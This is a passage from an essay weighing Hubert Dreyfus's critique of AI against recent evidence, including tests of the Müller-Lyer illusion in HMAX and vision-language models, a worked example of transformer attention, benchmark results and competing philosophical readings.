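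Computers have become useful in pattern recognition by working with people, as Dreyfus recommended. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, a neural network sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest ones, and one read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

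The results for ill-structured problems are harder to interpret, because a test usually supplies some of the structure. In September 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of several models with experienced professionals from 44 occupations, on tasks such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals, judging blind, rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half the cases. But each task came with instructions and the relevant files, so somebody had already worked out what the problem was, the step that Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do.

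### Tests of the Müller-Lyer claim

Dreyfus had denied that a scanning machine would be subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads.

Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013) tested the claim in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*. They used HMAX, a digital model of the part of the brain's visual system that recognises objects. It starts from the brightness of each pixel, detects edges in small patches, and combines the results over larger and larger areas. They trained it to decide whether the top line in a drawing was longer or shorter than the bottom one, using 450 drawings with crossed fins that cause no illusion. On new drawings with arrows that should not favour either line, the model was right 90 percent of the time.

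They then put outward fins on the top line and arrowheads on the bottom one. The model now misclassified a shorter top line as longer significantly more often. With fins at 40 degrees, it treated the lines as equal when they differed by about 12 pixels, in drawings where the longer line measured 120 to 240 pixels. The effect was stronger with fins at 20 degrees, as it is in people, and disappeared at 60 degrees.

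So a digital machine can have the illusion. A program that counted the black pixels in each line would find them equal, as Dreyfus said, but a digital machine need not measure lines that way. The effect is not limited to HMAX. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, cites two studies that found roughly the same illusion in standard image-recognition networks.

Experiments on models that handle pictures and text are less conclusive, because these models have also learned from descriptions of the illusion. When *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) removed the lines and left only the fins, GPT-5 and Gemini still gave the standard answer every time. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) altered familiar illusions so that, for example, two circles that are normally equal differed in size. The models still tended to give the answer that fitted the original.

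Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate memory from perception. He made new drawings of 25 illusions, along with reversed versions in which, for instance, the fins favoured the other line. He then asked two of Anthropic's models which line looked longer, before and after telling them the lines were equal. The table shows how often the models chose the line that looks longer to people, excluding answers of "same". Guessing would give about 50 percent. "Thinking" means the model could write out some reasoning before answering.

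| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with or without thinking | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without thinking | 47% | 41% |

When Watanabe asked which line *was* longer, instead of which looked longer, the models rarely gave the illusory answer. People who know the illusion can make the same distinction. But Watanabe points out that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. The HMAX result is better evidence against Dreyfus because that model had never processed any text.

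### How a trained network uses context

Language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for translation. A transformer divides a text into words or parts of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. At first "pen" has the same list in every sentence. The transformer then uses a calculation called attention to adjust the list to suit the context.

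From each word's list the program calculates three others, called a query, a key and a value. To find out how much "toy" matters to "pen", it multiplies the query for "pen" by the key for "toy", number by number, and adds up the products. It turns the resulting scores *s* into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Finally it multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results to the list for "pen".

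Suppose that each list has only two numbers, that the first is high for writing tools and the second for nursery furniture, and that "pen" starts as (1, 1). With invented scores and values, three of the words before "pen" in Bar-Hillel's story might contribute as follows:

| Word | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| toy | 2 | 0.67 | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| box | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 0.5) |
| in | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

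The weighted values add up to about (−0.33, 1.12), so "pen" becomes (0.67, 2.12), which is much closer to a playpen. If the only other words were "in" and "ink", and "ink" had a score of 2 and a value of (1.5, −0.5), "pen" would become (2.32, 0.56).

A real model uses thousands of numbers for each word, most of which have no meaning anyone could name, and repeats the adjustment in dozens of layers. Nobody enters the scores, and the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch the training program changes these numbers slightly to make the correct words more probable.

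Attention can handle a kind of context that a fixed number for each word cannot. Dreyfus observed that the look of someone's eyes may depend on the whole face, while the eyes also change how the nose and smile look. Words likewise affect one another in both directions in the part of a translation program that reads the original sentence. This does not create a vicious circle, because each layer calculates all the new lists from the old ones. The program also calculates new weights for every sentence, so the words that matter most can change from one sentence to the next.

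Trained networks run on discrete hardware. Computers often store each number in a network in 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 different values. In 1965 Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, who thought that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer, in which single components would not "carry out simple, easily described functions". Dreyfus took this to mean a machine that was not digital. A trained network fits Shannon's description well, but an ordinary digital computer can run it.

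### What the Dreyfus brothers said about networks

Dreyfus took neural networks much more seriously than heuristic programs. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering, blamed the long neglect of networks partly on a 1969 book by Minsky and Papert. Minsky and Papert had proved that networks with a single layer need an absurd number of units to do certain simple things, such as tell whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even. Many readers assumed that this was also true of networks with more layers, which the proofs did not cover.

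The brothers thought that success with layered networks would be important for philosophy because it might show that people can act intelligently without a theory of the world, even an unconscious one. They gave the example of a network by Geoffrey Hinton that had learned the relationships in a family. A few of its units roughly matched ideas that people use, such as generation or nationality, but most matched nothing recognisable.

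Dreyfus and Dreyfus were not confident that neural networks would succeed, and wrote that the approach "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". Their main worry was generalisation. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, but any set of examples belongs to many types. The numbers 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the differences are 2, 4 and 6. Most people agree about which answer is reasonable. Designers could make a network agree with them by limiting the generalisations it can make, but then it would have only the common sense they had built in for that task. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a network might require human needs and emotions, and a body like ours, to generalise as people do.

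Dreyfus repeated these doubts in his introduction to the 1992 edition of his book. In an article that year, he and his brother told the story of a network trained to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. It failed on new photographs because the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. Nobody has traced the experiment, and it may never have happened, but researchers have since documented many real mistakes of this kind.

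Later networks generalise better than the brothers expected, and with fewer built-in limits. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. So a machine can begin to learn what words mean without sharing a child's goals, which Wittgenstein's argument about "brown" seemed to rule out. But the recordings reflect what the child looked at and what his parents chose to talk about, so the network may have benefited from their goals. The go and illusion experiments show that the brothers were right to worry about odd generalisations, even in networks that usually perform very well.

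### New problems, long tasks and robots

The ARC Prize Foundation tests how well programs deal with problems that are new to them. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but every leading model scored below 1 percent at the time.

In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, it scored 99.9 percent. In both cases the model had to discover the aim of each game without being told. But each game does have a definite aim, whereas the vaguely dissatisfied person in Dreyfus's example may not have one yet.

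Programs have also become much better at using ordinary computers. OSWorld, a test that Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024, has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The people they tested completed about 72 percent of the tasks, and the best program completed 12 percent. By early 2026, developers of leading models were reporting scores close to the human figure.

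AI models are still less reliable on longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and no mistake can be corrected, the whole task succeeds only 37 percent of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In August 2025 it estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, but only tasks of about 25 minutes 80 percent of the time. Later models can complete much longer tasks, but they too are limited to shorter ones when they must succeed more often.

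Robots have to deal with a world like that of the horse race, in which nobody can list every fact that might matter. Driverless taxis are the most thoroughly tested of these robots. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles and had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The cars work only in areas the company has prepared for. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent Waymo's staff so many requests for help that some cars stopped and blocked the streets.

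Household robots are less advanced. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Their performance in new homes improved as the number of training homes rose to about 100. This suggests they had learned something general about kitchens, but they still made mistakes few adults would make.

### Three readings of the record

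One view is that Dreyfus has been refuted, because digital computers now do things he thought only people could do, such as translating ordinary language, playing go and working out the aim of an unfamiliar game. His 1965 prediction concerned digital computers of any kind, so it makes no difference that the successful programs are neural networks. If this view is right, the remaining failures, in robots and long tasks for example, will become rarer as developers improve the training and the machines. If progress stopped for many years well short of what people can do, that would be evidence against it.

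Others think the same record supports Dreyfus, since success with language and perception came only after researchers stopped writing explicit rules. The best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Dreyfus doubted in 1992 that it would work, and after decades and tens of millions of statements it had nothing like a person's common sense. People who hold this view should expect nobody to write a set of rules that can do what a language model does.

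This defence of Dreyfus has difficulties. Deep Blue succeeded with explicit rules, and Dreyfus had said that the successful machines would not be digital. Trained networks may also contain more recognisable ideas than the brothers thought. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of activity, spread over many units of a language model, that corresponded to things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But a list of such ideas is still far from a theory of how the model uses them.

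Recent followers of Heidegger, the German philosopher on whom Dreyfus relied, say that performance on tasks does not settle whether machines can reproduce human intelligence. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, admits that Dreyfus was "partially wrong on the engineering", and that attention can pick out what is relevant without endless rules. He argues that these programs still lack what Heidegger called care, the way things matter to people whose lives are finite, and so can never recognise that they are pursuing the wrong goal. His example is a hospital program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients.

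A language model can often explain what is wrong with that goal when asked. Shakeri could reply that the model only reproduces what people have written about such cases. But if no behaviour would count as recognising a bad goal, his claim, unlike Dreyfus's, is not a prediction about what machines can do.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the testable prediction that no transformer will ever stop hallucinating, or producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. They reason that a transformer has to continue the text and relates words only to other words. For example, a model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who lived some 1,900 years earlier, may invent an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the newest models rarely make this particular mistake, but think that extra training only hides the problem.

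Ackermann and Emanuilov overlook that a model can also continue a text with "I don't know." Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores −0.8 on average. Ackermann and Emanuilov would be right if models kept inventing some answers no matter what their training rewarded.

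People can also test the Dreyfus brothers' suggestion about needs and bodies. If it is right, machines without human needs or bodies will keep generalising in ways that seem strange to people, however many examples they learn from. KataGo's mistakes about rings of stones fit this prediction, but the prediction would be wrong if such mistakes became no more common in machines than in people.
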